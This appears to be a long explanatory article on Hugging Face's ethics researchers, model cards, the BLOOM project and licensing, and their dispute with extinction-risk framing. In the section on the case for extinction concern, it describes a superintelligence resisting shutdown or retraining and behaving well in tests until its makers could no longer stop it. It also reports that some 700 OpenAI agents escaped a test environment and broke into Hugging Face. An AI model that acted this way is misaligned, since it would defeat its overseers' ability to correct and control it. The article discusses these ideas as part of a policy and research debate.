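# Hugging Face's open-science ethics and its researchers' case against existential-risk framing

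## The company, its ethics researchers and the terms of the dispute

Hugging Face, an American company based in New York, runs the main public platform for sharing artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers upload models and datasets to its website, the Hub, where other people can download, run and change them. Since 2021 the company has also employed researchers who study the ethics and social effects of AI. Several have argued publicly that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention away from the damage AI systems already do, and that openness, documentation and measuring energy use are a better response. Other people, including some at the laboratories that build the most capable systems, believe that extinction is a real possibility and that preventing it should come first.

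### From a chatbot for teenagers to a library of models

The company grew out of a 2011 meeting between two Frenchmen, Clément Delangue and Julien Chaumond, according to *Hugging Face, the French start-up that became AI’s warehouse*, a report by the news agency AFP on TechCentral.ie. Delangue had been starting businesses since his teens. Chaumond was an engineer from the École Polytechnique with a computer science degree from Stanford. Thomas Wolf, another Polytechnique graduate, had a doctorate in quantum physics and had worked as an intellectual property lawyer. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, reports that Wolf joined them through a study group they had organised around an online Stanford engineering course, and that he and Chaumond also played in a band together.

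They founded the firm in New York in 2016, because Delangue already lived there, and named it after the emoji of a smiling face with open hands. Their first product was a chatbot for teenagers. In his launch post on Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products, Delangue wrote that the bot's goal was "not to be useful or accurate but to be fun and emotional". A few thousand teenagers had already exchanged more than a million messages with it during six months of private testing, and he reported that over 30% of users had expressed an emotional connection to it. VentureBeat reported at the time that he compared the bond to the one people have with pets. By contrast, the company's chief ethics scientist would later complain that people use words such as "learn" to pretend that machines and human minds do the same thing.

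Hugging Face changed direction in late 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model that other developers could adapt to their own tasks. The company had by then begun to give away the software behind its chatbot, and it found more demand for the software among programmers than for the chatbot among teenagers. By December 2019 it was raising $15 million to build a general library of language software. That library, Transformers, lets a programmer download, train and run a published model with little code of their own, and the Hub supplies the models. *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Eric Hartford, who makes an open model called Dolphin, calling Transformers "the gatekeeper for model releases". That role helps to explain why the views of a fairly small firm's ethics staff matter to outsiders, because what Hugging Face asks of people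 who publish a model reaches a great many of them.

By September 2026 the Hub held more than two million models and had 18 million users. Hugging Face earns money mainly by storing data, renting out computing power and selling tools for managing AI. It had about 60 employees in 2021, when its best-known ethicist joined, and about 250 in 2025.

Hugging Face has its headquarters outside Paris and raised its largest sums from American investors, but even careful publications get confused about its nationality. TIME called it "Paris-based" in 2023. The mistake is easy to understand. The company spent time in Station F, a large start-up incubator in Paris, and later helped to run a programme for European start-ups there. Delangue announced a new Paris office in late 2024, in a post on Hugging Face's *Society & Ethics* page, and in 2025 the company bought a French maker of humanoid robots. He says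 a big part of the team is French. The French press treats the firm as a national story. Lellouche (2026), in *C'est officiel, Nvidia rachète Hugging Face*, traced its path from a "Tamagotchi" for adolescents to an indispensable platform founded by three Frenchmen. When the American chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026, France's economy minister described the deal as a wake-up call for Europe.

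### The researchers

Margaret Mitchell joined Hugging Face in August 2021, at first to lead work on data governance, according to Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan* (2021). She had founded Google's Ethical AI team and led it with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In 2020 the two wrote a paper arguing that large language models entrench social inequality, partly because companies put size ahead of safety. Mitchell and Gebru say that Google then forced them out. According to TIME, Google said that it fired Mitchell for violating its code of conduct and that Gebru resigned. By 2023 Mitchell was Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist.

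Yacine Jernite heads the company's Machine Learning and Society team. He earned a doctorate at New York University and was then a postdoctoral researcher at Meta's AI laboratory until 2020, according to *Yacine Jernite*, his contributor biography at Tech Policy Press. The team formed in mid-2022 out of a large open research project that Hugging Face had hosted. Giada Pistilli, a philosopher with a doctorate from the Sorbonne, became principal ethicist in May 2022. According to her résumé, she works in Paris and also leads the platform's content policy, so she has had to decide what the Hub will refuse to host as well as write about such decisions.

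Irene Solaiman worked at OpenAI on the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 before she became Hugging Face's head of global policy in April 2022. She has been its chief policy officer since 2025. Avijit Ghosh wrote *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* in 2025 with Mitchell, Pistilli and Sasha Luccioni. All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell* lists all four as Hugging Face colleagues.

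Luccioni, who has a doctorate in AI, led the company's work on AI and climate. She is the only member of the group known for certain to have left. On 13 May 2026 she and Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly of the software company Salesforce, launched the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm in Montréal (BetaKit: *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture*). Goldman (2026), in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*, also calls her a former Hugging Face employee; she had been there about five years. In November 2026 her website listed her as the new firm's chief scientific officer. Her statements since the spring of 2026 therefore represent her own views or her firm's.

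The evidence for the others varies in quality. All three founders were in place when the company announced the sale in September 2026, Delangue as chief executive, Chaumond as chief technology officer and Wolf as chief scientist. Solaiman published a survey of open-source AI on Hugging Face's blog in March 2026. Jernite's biography still listed his post in June, and Tech Policy Press' *Giada Pistilli* still listed hers in August, though contributors do not always update such pages when they change jobs. Mitchell and Ghosh were certainly at the company in 2025 and probably still were at the end of 2026, but there is less public evidence for them.

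### The terms

Existential-risk framing means presenting AI mainly as a possible cause of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control. Present harms are damage that AI systems already do, such as bias, the use of people's work or likeness without their consent, and pollution. Luccioni gave an example in Hawaii in August 2026, when she described AI-made art as "remixing human creativity scraped off the web without permission or pay", according to Maui News' *RISE Maui speaker examines costs of AI* (2026). The two concerns are compatible, and many people hold both. The distraction argument adds the claim that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms. This claim is about how the press, legislators and funders behave, so it could be true even if extinction were likely.

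Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Mitchell told TIME that it was "great" for companies to want systems aligned with human values, and added that women and people of color had been talking about this for 20 years. But she objected that the companies ignore value pluralism, the fact that people hold different and sometimes incompatible values, and treat the matter in an "oversimplified mathematical way". An alignment researcher could accept all of this and reply that another problem has to be solved first, because nobody can yet reliably give a very capable system any chosen set of values.

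Open weights means publishing a model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does, so that anyone can download and run it. Open science also requires publishing the data, code, methods and failures, so that others can check the work. With only the weights, an outsider can test how a model behaves but may be unable to find out whose writing it was trained on or what the developers tried and abandoned. In a post hosted by Hugging Face (2025), Jernite, Pistilli, Luccioni and their colleague Lucie-Aimée Kaffee go further, arguing that "truly" open science should let other people question the researchers' framing and adapt their methods, as well as verify their results.

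The usual objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them once a malicious user has a copy. Mitchell grants that malicious people can use open models, but doubts that the net harm is large. She argued to TIME that someone running a model on a personal computer needs a social network or similar service to spread harmful material widely, and that safeguards belong there. Her argument is persuasive for disinformation, which needs an audience, but much less so for misuse that doesn't, such as breaking into a computer network.

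### The case for concern about extinction

Several AI laboratories are trying to build superintelligence, meaning systems whose general abilities exceed those of humans across most domains. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group critical of the idea, uses much the same definition but stresses that such systems are hypothetical and not inevitable. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system would pursue the goals its makers intend. If its goals differed even somewhat, it would have a reason to resist being switched off or retrained, since either could stop it from achieving them, and by assumption it would be more capable than the people trying to correct it. Engineers normally learn from a technology's failures and repair it, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to do so, so even a modest probability of such a failure justifies a great deal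 of work in advance. A researcher at Mila, the Montréal AI institute, argued in an essay for Imagining the Digital Future (2026) that reducing the risk of extinction ought to override other priorities, since every other effort at resilience is meaningless if humanity does not survive. Some people at AI companies share the worry. Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, according to Fortune (2026). In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

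Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and others may reasonably put it far lower. But a danger that falls within ten years threatens people now alive, so one need not care about distant generations to think it urgent. This affects a common reply from critics, who often tie concern about extinction to longtermism, the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today.

Mitchell rejects an earlier step in the argument. TIME's *Margaret Mitchell* places her in a "third camp", neither utopian nor dystopian, which holds that AI is less powerful than many people claim and that talk of its ending the world helps the companies that promote it. If AI is much weaker than advertised, the danger is smaller. The commercial benefit of doom talk is a reason to distrust some of the people raising the alarm, but it has no bearing on whether they are right. Axios found the same suspicion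 around Hubinger's post, which many readers took for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. The claim that AI is weaker than advertised has become harder to defend since July 2026, when some 700 autonomous agents built by OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

### Whether the company has a position

Hugging Face appears never to have adopted an official position on extinction risk. The best evidence is the company's list of its submissions and statements to policymakers, which has 36 items addressed to American, European and British authorities between June 2022 and March 2026. Neither extinction nor existential risk appears in any title. The closest item is a set of comments from December 2024 on "systemic risks", the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A filing on another subject could still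 contain a passage on extinction risk, but a company that wanted to state a position would probably have done so more visibly.

Hugging Face's official statements are about openness and the conditions attached to it. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (2022) lists the firm's founding values as collaboration, responsibility and transparency, with reproducibility added once researchers began to use the Hub. In its *Written evidence (LLM0019)* to the British Parliament, the company argues for "ethical openness", in which wide access comes with many kinds of safeguard, and warns that the makers of a fully closed model may lack outside expertise to guide its alignment. In testimony to the US House of Representatives in June 2023, Delangue asked for documentation and better risk evaluation for all AI systems, however open or closed. A person could accept most of these positions whether they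 put the chance of extinction at 10% or at zero.

Individual researchers, chiefly Mitchell and Luccioni, hold the sharper position. The Machine Learning and Society team comes close to a collective stance with its working rule, "Start from the AI we see", under which it picks research questions from activity on the Hub. The rule is neutral on extinction, but in practice it steers the team towards systems that people already use rather than ones that nobody has built.

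It is not always clear when Hugging Face's researchers speak for the company, because it has no separate government-affairs department and describes its policy work as "rooted in the expertise of our many researchers and developers". Mitchell's statement to a Senate forum in November 2023 is on the company's list. Four months earlier, under the same job title, she spoke to House Democrats about how to direct attention among AI's many possible harms. Those remarks, published as *Opening Thoughts of Margaret Mitchell* (Mitchell, 2023), are not on the list, so it is safer to read them as her own.

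## 2018 to 2022: model cards and accountability through documentation

Hugging Face asks people who publish models on the Hub to include a model card, a kind of documentation that Mitchell helped devise at Google three years before she joined Hugging Face. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should attach a one- or two-page card explaining what the model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. Eight of the nine authors, including Timnit Gebru, worked at Google.

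Mitchell and colleagues were responding to failures that came to light only after people were using the products. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face, and she and others later showed that such systems made errors disproportionately often on darker-skinned women. The companies selling them had published very little that would have warned buyers. Mitchell and colleagues compare this with car safety, where engineers introduced crash-test dummies with female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

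### What a card contains

A card has nine sections. The first gives the model's maker, date, version, type and licence, and an address for complaints. The section on intended use also lists uses that the makers advise against, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. The next section covers factors that might affect performance, including groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and surroundings such as lighting. In the metrics section, the makers explain which errors they counted and why. Separate sections describe the testing and training data, and a results section breaks the metrics down by factor. The last two sections cover ethical considerations and caveats, such as relevant groups that the tests left out.

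The results section is central to the proposal. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends that it cover combinations of characteristics as well as single ones, and explains why with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. Emma DeGraffenreid claimed that the company discriminated against Black women. The judges answered that it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries and the Black people it hired were male factory workers, so the separate totals hid the fact that Black women got neither kind of job.

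One of the paper's two example cards describes a program that decides whether a face in a photograph is smiling. The researchers tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and set it so that the four error rates they tracked were all between 4% and 14%. When they split the results by age and gender, they found that the program's "smiling" labels were much more likely to be wrong for older men than for anyone else, a difference that an average over all the photographs can hide.

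| | Everyone else | Older men | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, labelled "smiling" | 405 | 27 | 432 |
| Smiling, labelled "not smiling" | 45 | 3 | 48 |
| Not smiling, labelled "smiling" | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| Not smiling, labelled "not smiling" | 423 | 61 | 484 |
| Share of all labels that are right | 92% | 88% | 91.6% |
| False negative rate (smiles missed) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate (unsmiling faces labelled "smiling") | 6% | 12.9% | 6.9% |
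| False discovery rate ("smiling" labels that are wrong) | 6.3% | 25% | 7.7% |
| False omission rate ("not smiling" labels that are wrong) | 9.6% | 4.7% | 9% |

A buyer who saw only the last column would learn that about one "smiling" label in 13 is wrong, but not that the figure for older men is one in four. Overall accuracy differs by only four points between the groups, and the false omission rate is lower for older men. Part of the gap arises because the older men in this example smile less often, which leaves fewer correct "smiling" labels to offset the wrong ones. Even if the program mislabelled their unsmiling faces at the same 6% rate as everyone else's, about 13% of their "smiling" labels would be wrong. Somebody therefore has to choose which error matters, and people will choose differently. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the operators of a surveillance system want it to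 miss few targets, while the people under surveillance want few false alarms. They recommend publishing all the rates and stating which ones the makers tried to keep low.

Splitting the results also makes the error rates less certain, because each division leaves fewer cases to count. Nine errors among 36 labels are compatible with a true rate from roughly one in seven to two in five. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes confidence intervals for this reason, but a developer with a small test set may have nothing reliable to report about the people a card is supposed to protect.

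The other example card covers a program from Jigsaw, Google's sister company, that scores online comments for toxicity. The testers inserted different identity terms into the same template sentences and checked how well the program separated toxic sentences from harmless ones. The first version did badly on sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", as some users had already noticed. The fifth version did much better.

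Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge gaps in both cards. The smile card has no results by race or skin type because CelebA lacked those labels, although researchers already knew that skin type affected such systems. The toxicity card describes the sources of its training data in general terms and calls the data proprietary. Mitchell and colleagues allow companies to keep such information private. They also concede that a card depends on its writer's integrity and that, at least in the near term, no standard was likely to be strict enough to prevent misleading cards. They wanted cards to be used alongside outside audits.

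### Stochastic Parrots and Mitchell's departure from Google

Two years later Mitchell and Gebru applied similar demands to large language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which asked whether such models could be too big. Mitchell signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", giving her affiliation as "The Aether".

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" traces energy cost, bias and poor documentation to one cause, the growth of language models and their training text. Larger models take more energy to train, and the paper argues that the people most exposed to climate change are among the least likely to benefit. It asks whether it is fair for residents of the Maldives to bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones for their own language, Dhivehi. More text does not bring in more points of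 view. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. One widely used collection of web text leaves out any page containing one of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, and so loses pages written by and for gay and transgender people.

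The size of a dataset also makes these faults hard to find, because nobody can read all the text once it is collected. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* uses the term "documentation debt" for datasets that are undocumented and already too large to document. It recommends that developers budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much data as they can afford to document. The documentation budget would then limit the size of the model. Developers who followed this rule could hardly have built the large language models that came later, which helps explain why the proposal met so much resistance.

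*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* also makes an early argument similar to the distraction argument. It argues that the great effort researchers put into beating tests of language understanding came at the expense of other work, and that the models understood nothing. It calls a language model a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together by probability without any reference to meaning. This claim has held up less well than the rest of the paper. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how much AI companies disclose, mentions models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is hard to reconcile with stringing words together without reference to meaning. But the case for documentation does not depend on the models being incapable, and people have more reason to want records of a system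 that can do a great deal.

Google had accepted documentation in principle. In July 2020 it released a free toolkit for making model cards, and Google's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (2020) thanks Mitchell and Gebru. According to Bloomberg, however, the company dismissed Gebru after she refused to retract *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Bender (2022), in slides on the paper's history, dates the dismissal to 2 December 2020, though Google calls it a resignation.

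Mitchell then began to document what had happened to Gebru, and used software to search through emails for evidence of discrimination. Google locked her out of its network in January and fired her on 19 February 2021. The company said she had removed confidential business documents and other employees' private data (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). Her union had earlier said it was concerned about retaliation for her activism and her support of Gebru. On the day of the firing, Google's head of research acknowledged to staff that the company should have handled Gebru's case "with more sensitivity".

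The paper came out in March 2021, after both women had left Google, although TIME's profile of Mitchell places the firings in the fallout from its publication. The dispute began with the paper, but Google fired Mitchell over what she did in response to Gebru's dismissal. The public record doesn't show whether Google would have treated another employee the same way for the same conduct.

### Cards on the Hub

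Hugging Face was already recommending model cards when it hired Mitchell. Delangue told Bloomberg in August 2021 that about a quarter of the 20,000 projects on the site used them. He said ethics should be part of everyone's job, and he did not want a separate ethics team that colleagues consulted once in a while. Mitchell said she would not have to "shoehorn in" ethical processes, because many basic values were in place.

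Her additions were mostly practical. Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*, which she wrote with Ezi Ozoani and Marissa Gerchick in 2022, came with a new template, an annotated version explaining how to fill it in, and a tool that lets people who cannot program write a card. The three hoped that a single document could serve developers, students, policymakers and the people a model affects, though they recognised that this was difficult.

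On the Hub, a card is the text file that appears on each model's front page, and the uploader decides what it contains. It begins with labels, such as the model's language, licence and training dataset, which the website uses to sort search results. Uploaders who want people to find their models therefore have a reason to fill in the labels, but they have no comparable reward for writing about the models' failures. Hugging Face's course for developers, *Building a model card*, describes the card as arguably as important as the model file, but adds that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models".

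### What developers fill in

Liang, Rajani and colleagues, a team that included two Hugging Face employees, counted 74,970 models on the Hub as of 1 October 2022 and found model cards for 32,111 of them, or about 43% (*What's documented in AI?*, 2024). The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

The researchers searched each card for keywords to see which of the usual sections were filled in. They found a training section in 74.3% of cards, but a limitations section in only 17.4%, an evaluation section in 15.4% and an environmental impact section in 2%. Software that builds a model and writes part of its card automatically appears to have produced 542 of the 639 environmental sections. Even among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, only 39% discussed limitations and 47% discussed evaluation.

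Liang and colleagues found that the evaluation sections that did exist tended to report one figure for a whole test set. This is the most damaging finding for the original proposal, because model cards were invented mainly to report results broken down within the test set, and they had spread across the Hub largely without such results.

The team also tested whether better cards increase downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added, and used 92 similar models without new cards as a control group. In the second batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 48%, while the control group showed no significant change. In the first batch of 26, they rose by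 2.2%, against 2.4% for the control group, so the cards seem to have had no effect there.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, since the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and would have affected the control models too. They are right to ask for a larger trial, but more downloads would show only that a good card makes a model more attractive. The cards are meant to help people avoid bad uses, and the experiment could not measure whether any card did so.

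Later work on the Hub mostly confirms the pattern. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's design, computing needs and test metrics, but only about 20% had anything on interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. These cards look much fuller than those in the 2022 count, probably because a selected sample of 100 leaves out most of the neglected models. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models that found training datasets disclosed for 14% and information about bias for 18%. Even a completed card can mislead, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claim and what independent users get.

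Disclosure of training data has fallen even among the models that people use most. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models with disclosed training data made up over 79% of Hub downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. The Hub still offers more open models every year, but a growing share of downloads goes to models whose makers share the weights without disclosing the training data.

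The Transparency Index covers the large developers, whether or not they publish on the Hub. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of its data to the effects of its products. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025, when Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies. The fall overstates the decline in transparency, because the scoring changed and four of the 13 companies were new to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added new indicators and made several old ones stricter. But some companies did withdraw information. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not, although it was one of the highest scorers.

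The Index also provides mixed evidence that openness brings documentation. Developers of open models scored higher on average than developers of closed ones, but IBM, with a record 95, and AI21 Labs account for that lead. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged only 30.

### Documentation compared with alignment

Alignment researchers and advocates of documentation have different standards for an acceptable model. Advocates of documentation want outsiders to be able to find out what the makers tested, and they want someone to be answerable when the model fails. Alignment researchers want the model to do what people intend, including in situations nobody has tried. The toxicity program shows how the two standards fit together. Results split by identity term reveal the fault in the first version, but engineers had to change the model to fix it. The results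 for the fifth version give outsiders a reason to believe the change worked.

A card cannot describe behaviour that nobody has measured, which is a serious weakness. The smile card could at least note the gap in its test, because Buolamwini and others had already shown that skin type mattered. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* explains why testing will never find every bias in a language model. The automatic tools used to detect toxic text are themselves biased, and testers must know in advance which groups to check. Ideas of what counts as harmful also differ between cultures and change with time. People can also put a general-purpose model, unlike a smile detector, to uses that its makers never thought of.

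The problem is worse for someone worried about extinction. Model cards belong to the same tradition as crash tests and drug trials, in which people learn from each failure, but people might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence. Its model card would contain nothing alarming if the system behaved well in every test and turned on its makers only once they could no longer stop it.

The usual reply is that nobody can check a safety claim without documentation. If a laboratory announces that its model is aligned but publishes neither its tests nor its results, outsiders have only its word. This is correct, and it shows that the difficulty of measurement affects alignment too, since a laboratory also relies on tests to find out whether its training has worked. But good training might improve a model's behaviour in situations that nobody tested, even if nobody could prove it, whereas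 a model card can't improve behaviour unless someone acts on it. The reply is a good answer to a company that asks for trust, but not to a critic who thinks the available tests are inadequate. A card that accurately reports those tests could even give false comfort.

Accountability is also weaker in practice than in theory. A card may name the responsible company, but on the Hub nothing happens to a developer who leaves the limitations section empty. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports published with model releases and 248 later sources, and interviewed developers. They found that companies gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped to sell a product or met a legal requirement. The paper, which Ghosh, Jernite and Solaiman of Hugging Face co-wrote, concludes that governments should make disclosure compulsory. The evidence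 supports this conclusion, but it also implies that voluntary cards, the method Hugging Face chose, were never likely to be enough. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes that the European AI Act now requires some of the information that Liang and colleagues found missing.

The two approaches come closest in the laboratories' own system cards, which cover a model together with the safeguards around it. OpenAI published model cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3, then a system card for its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ozoani and colleagues include all three in their survey of the field. Developers now often publish a model card or system card with test results when they release a new system. Wan and colleagues report that several companies have said they needed safeguards to bring biological risks down to an acceptable level before release. In such a disclosure, the company reports a danger it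 measured, the change it made in response, and its claim that the change was sufficient.

Outsiders can rarely verify the evaluations that companies publish. Wan and colleagues report that companies tend to disclose their evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them, and that only some let independent evaluators test a model before release. No company in the Index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a good score comes from memorized answers. System cards are therefore considerably better than no disclosure, but in most cases the public must still trust the company's account of its own work.

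Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on present harms, such as bias and environmental impact, was sparse and in decline, and that outside researchers had done broader and more rigorous work on bias. Outsiders cannot fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its data came from, what it paid the people who filtered it and how much computing power it used. The interviews suggest that reporting declined because neither customers nor the law had given companies much reason to do it. A supporter of the distraction argument might instead blame the attention that laboratories now give to catastrophic risks.

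## 2021 to 2023: BigScience, BLOOM and openness as an ethical method

In 2021 Hugging Face began to organise BigScience, a project in which outsiders would build a language model themselves instead of reading a model card about one that somebody else had built. It started as a joint effort between the company and French researchers in language technology, and produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) explain in *BLOOM* that rich organisations had built most large models and often kept them private, which shut most researchers out. BigScience would publish the weights, the code, as much of the data as it could and a log of what went wrong.

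### The people and the charter

GENCI, the French agency that provides supercomputers for research, gave BigScience time on Jean Zay, a publicly funded machine run by the national research centre CNRS. Training took about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors, one or two of which failed each week. The model processed 366 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BigScience added the last 25 billion, which were repeats, because research published during training had suggested that models of this size needed more text.

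More than 1,200 people registered and hundreds contributed directly. They came from 38 countries, the largest number from the United States, and included lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists as well as programmers. Jernite, Luccioni, Mitchell, Pistilli and Wolf all took part.

The participants also wrote an ethical charter, which lists inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility as values worth pursuing for their own sake and treats others, such as working in many languages, as replaceable means to them. Members drafted the text together, specialists in ethics and law revised it, and anyone who disagreed with a value could object. Since the drafters expected members to hold different values, they borrowed the idea of harmony from Confucian ethics, which assumes that different parties coexist and judges what is right in context. The charter was a practical attempt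 at the value pluralism that Mitchell accuses AI companies of ignoring. But harmony provides no rule for when openness conflicts with responsibility, and BigScience soon faced two such conflicts, over its data and over misuse of the model.

The charter defines responsibility as social and environmental, and in line with this the project published BLOOM's carbon footprint. The charter does not mention losing control of AI systems. It acknowledges that nobody can predict every use of the project's work, and relies on the model card and the licence to address that problem.

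### Choosing 1.6 terabytes of text

BigScience began with eight of the world's largest languages and recruited fluent speakers of each. On the advice of language communities, it widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, which covers much of sub-Saharan Africa, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three fluent speakers could add another language if they agreed to choose its sources and supervise its processing. Volunteers identified 252 sources, and fluent speakers set the filters for their own languages. The filters targeted spam and garbled text and were meant to ignore subject matter, unlike the lists of "bad" words used to filter some earlier collections.

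The project sought permission from some owners of text, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept each source separate until late in the process so that people could trace it. BigScience published 223 of the 498 datasets in the finished collection, called ROOTS. It held back the other 275 because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with their custodians, though researchers could apply to study them.

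Mitchell and Gebru had advised developers to collect only as much text as they could document. BigScience tried harder than most to follow that advice but still fell short. It took 38% of ROOTS from OSCAR, a general web crawl, partly because this was standard practice and partly because it needed the volume to use all its computing time. Le Scao and colleagues considered OSCAR the greatest privacy risk in the collection and used software to remove items such as social security numbers. They had also hoped to set up an international organisation for long-term data governance, but ran out of time.

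Including a language in the training data did not guarantee that BLOOM would handle it well. English made up 30% of the text, while the 22 Niger-Congo languages, nearly half of the 46, together made up less than 0.03%. The project found only 170 kilobytes of Chitumbuka, less than a short novel. Careful selection of sources by volunteers could not make up for the lack of online text. In one test of translation into English, BLOOM scored 37 out of 100 from Swahili, better than a small specialised system's 30, but only 4 from Yoruba.

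### What the licence can enforce

BLOOM came out on 12 July 2022, according to Desmond's *Data is the New Focus of Seriously Ethical AI*. Its code has an ordinary open-source licence, but its weights have a Responsible AI License, or RAIL. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues had proposed this kind of licence in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) to give ethical guidelines legal force. Anyone may download, run, change and redistribute BLOOM free of charge, but they must avoid 13 listed uses and impose the same restrictions on anyone they pass the model to.

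ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (2022) reproduces the list, which forbids harassment, impersonation, medical advice, predicting who will commit a crime, and publishing machine-written text without labelling it. These are present harms or close to them. No item mentions weapons or attacks on computer networks, which only the general ban on illegal use would cover. That omission was reasonable for BLOOM, which was much worse at writing code than OpenAI's specialised Codex models, but it would be serious in a licence for a stronger model.

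The licence is difficult to enforce because the licensor must first notice a violation, and someone who runs BLOOM on a private server leaves no public trace. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) explain in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* that existing software can help find where people use licensed code but is less able to detect what they use it for. The licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but nobody at BigScience can switch off a copy on another person's computer.

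The legal basis is also weak, at least in the United States. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably does not protect model weights, and a licence normally depends on copyright in the thing licensed. The terms might survive as a contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. People widely used Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose licence derives from BLOOM's, to make sexual images of others without consent, yet Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over such licence terms. The San Francisco city attorney sued some website operators instead.

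Even if a legal claim under BLOOM's license were sound, someone would have to bring it. The licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a large group of volunteers in which no one is clearly responsible for hiring a lawyer. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which introduces a version of the license for other models, leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion and warns that the restrictions might not be enough to stop misuse.

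Restrictions also disappear as people build on one another's work. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects and found that 35.5% of transitions from a model to an application dropped restrictive clauses. If owners need compliance, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises them to add a contract or control who can download the files.

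The RAIL Initiative defends the licence mainly as a deterrent. This is plausible for a hospital or a bank, whose lawyers read licences, but much less so for an anonymous harasser. The ban on medical advice will therefore mostly restrain people who might have given it carefully. Still, a licence lets the makers state publicly what they consider misuse, and many developers want that. McDuff and colleagues found licences with clauses restricting use on about 12% of the roughly 650,000 licensed models they examined on the Hub. Advocates of open-source software object that anyone should be free to run a program for any purpose, so BLOOM is not open source by their definition.

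### Solaiman's gradient

In February 2023, Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* proposed a vocabulary for choices like these, replacing the division between open and closed models with six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example, as first released |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or results the developer selects | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More access over a planned period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
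| Hosted | A website or app that runs the model | ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

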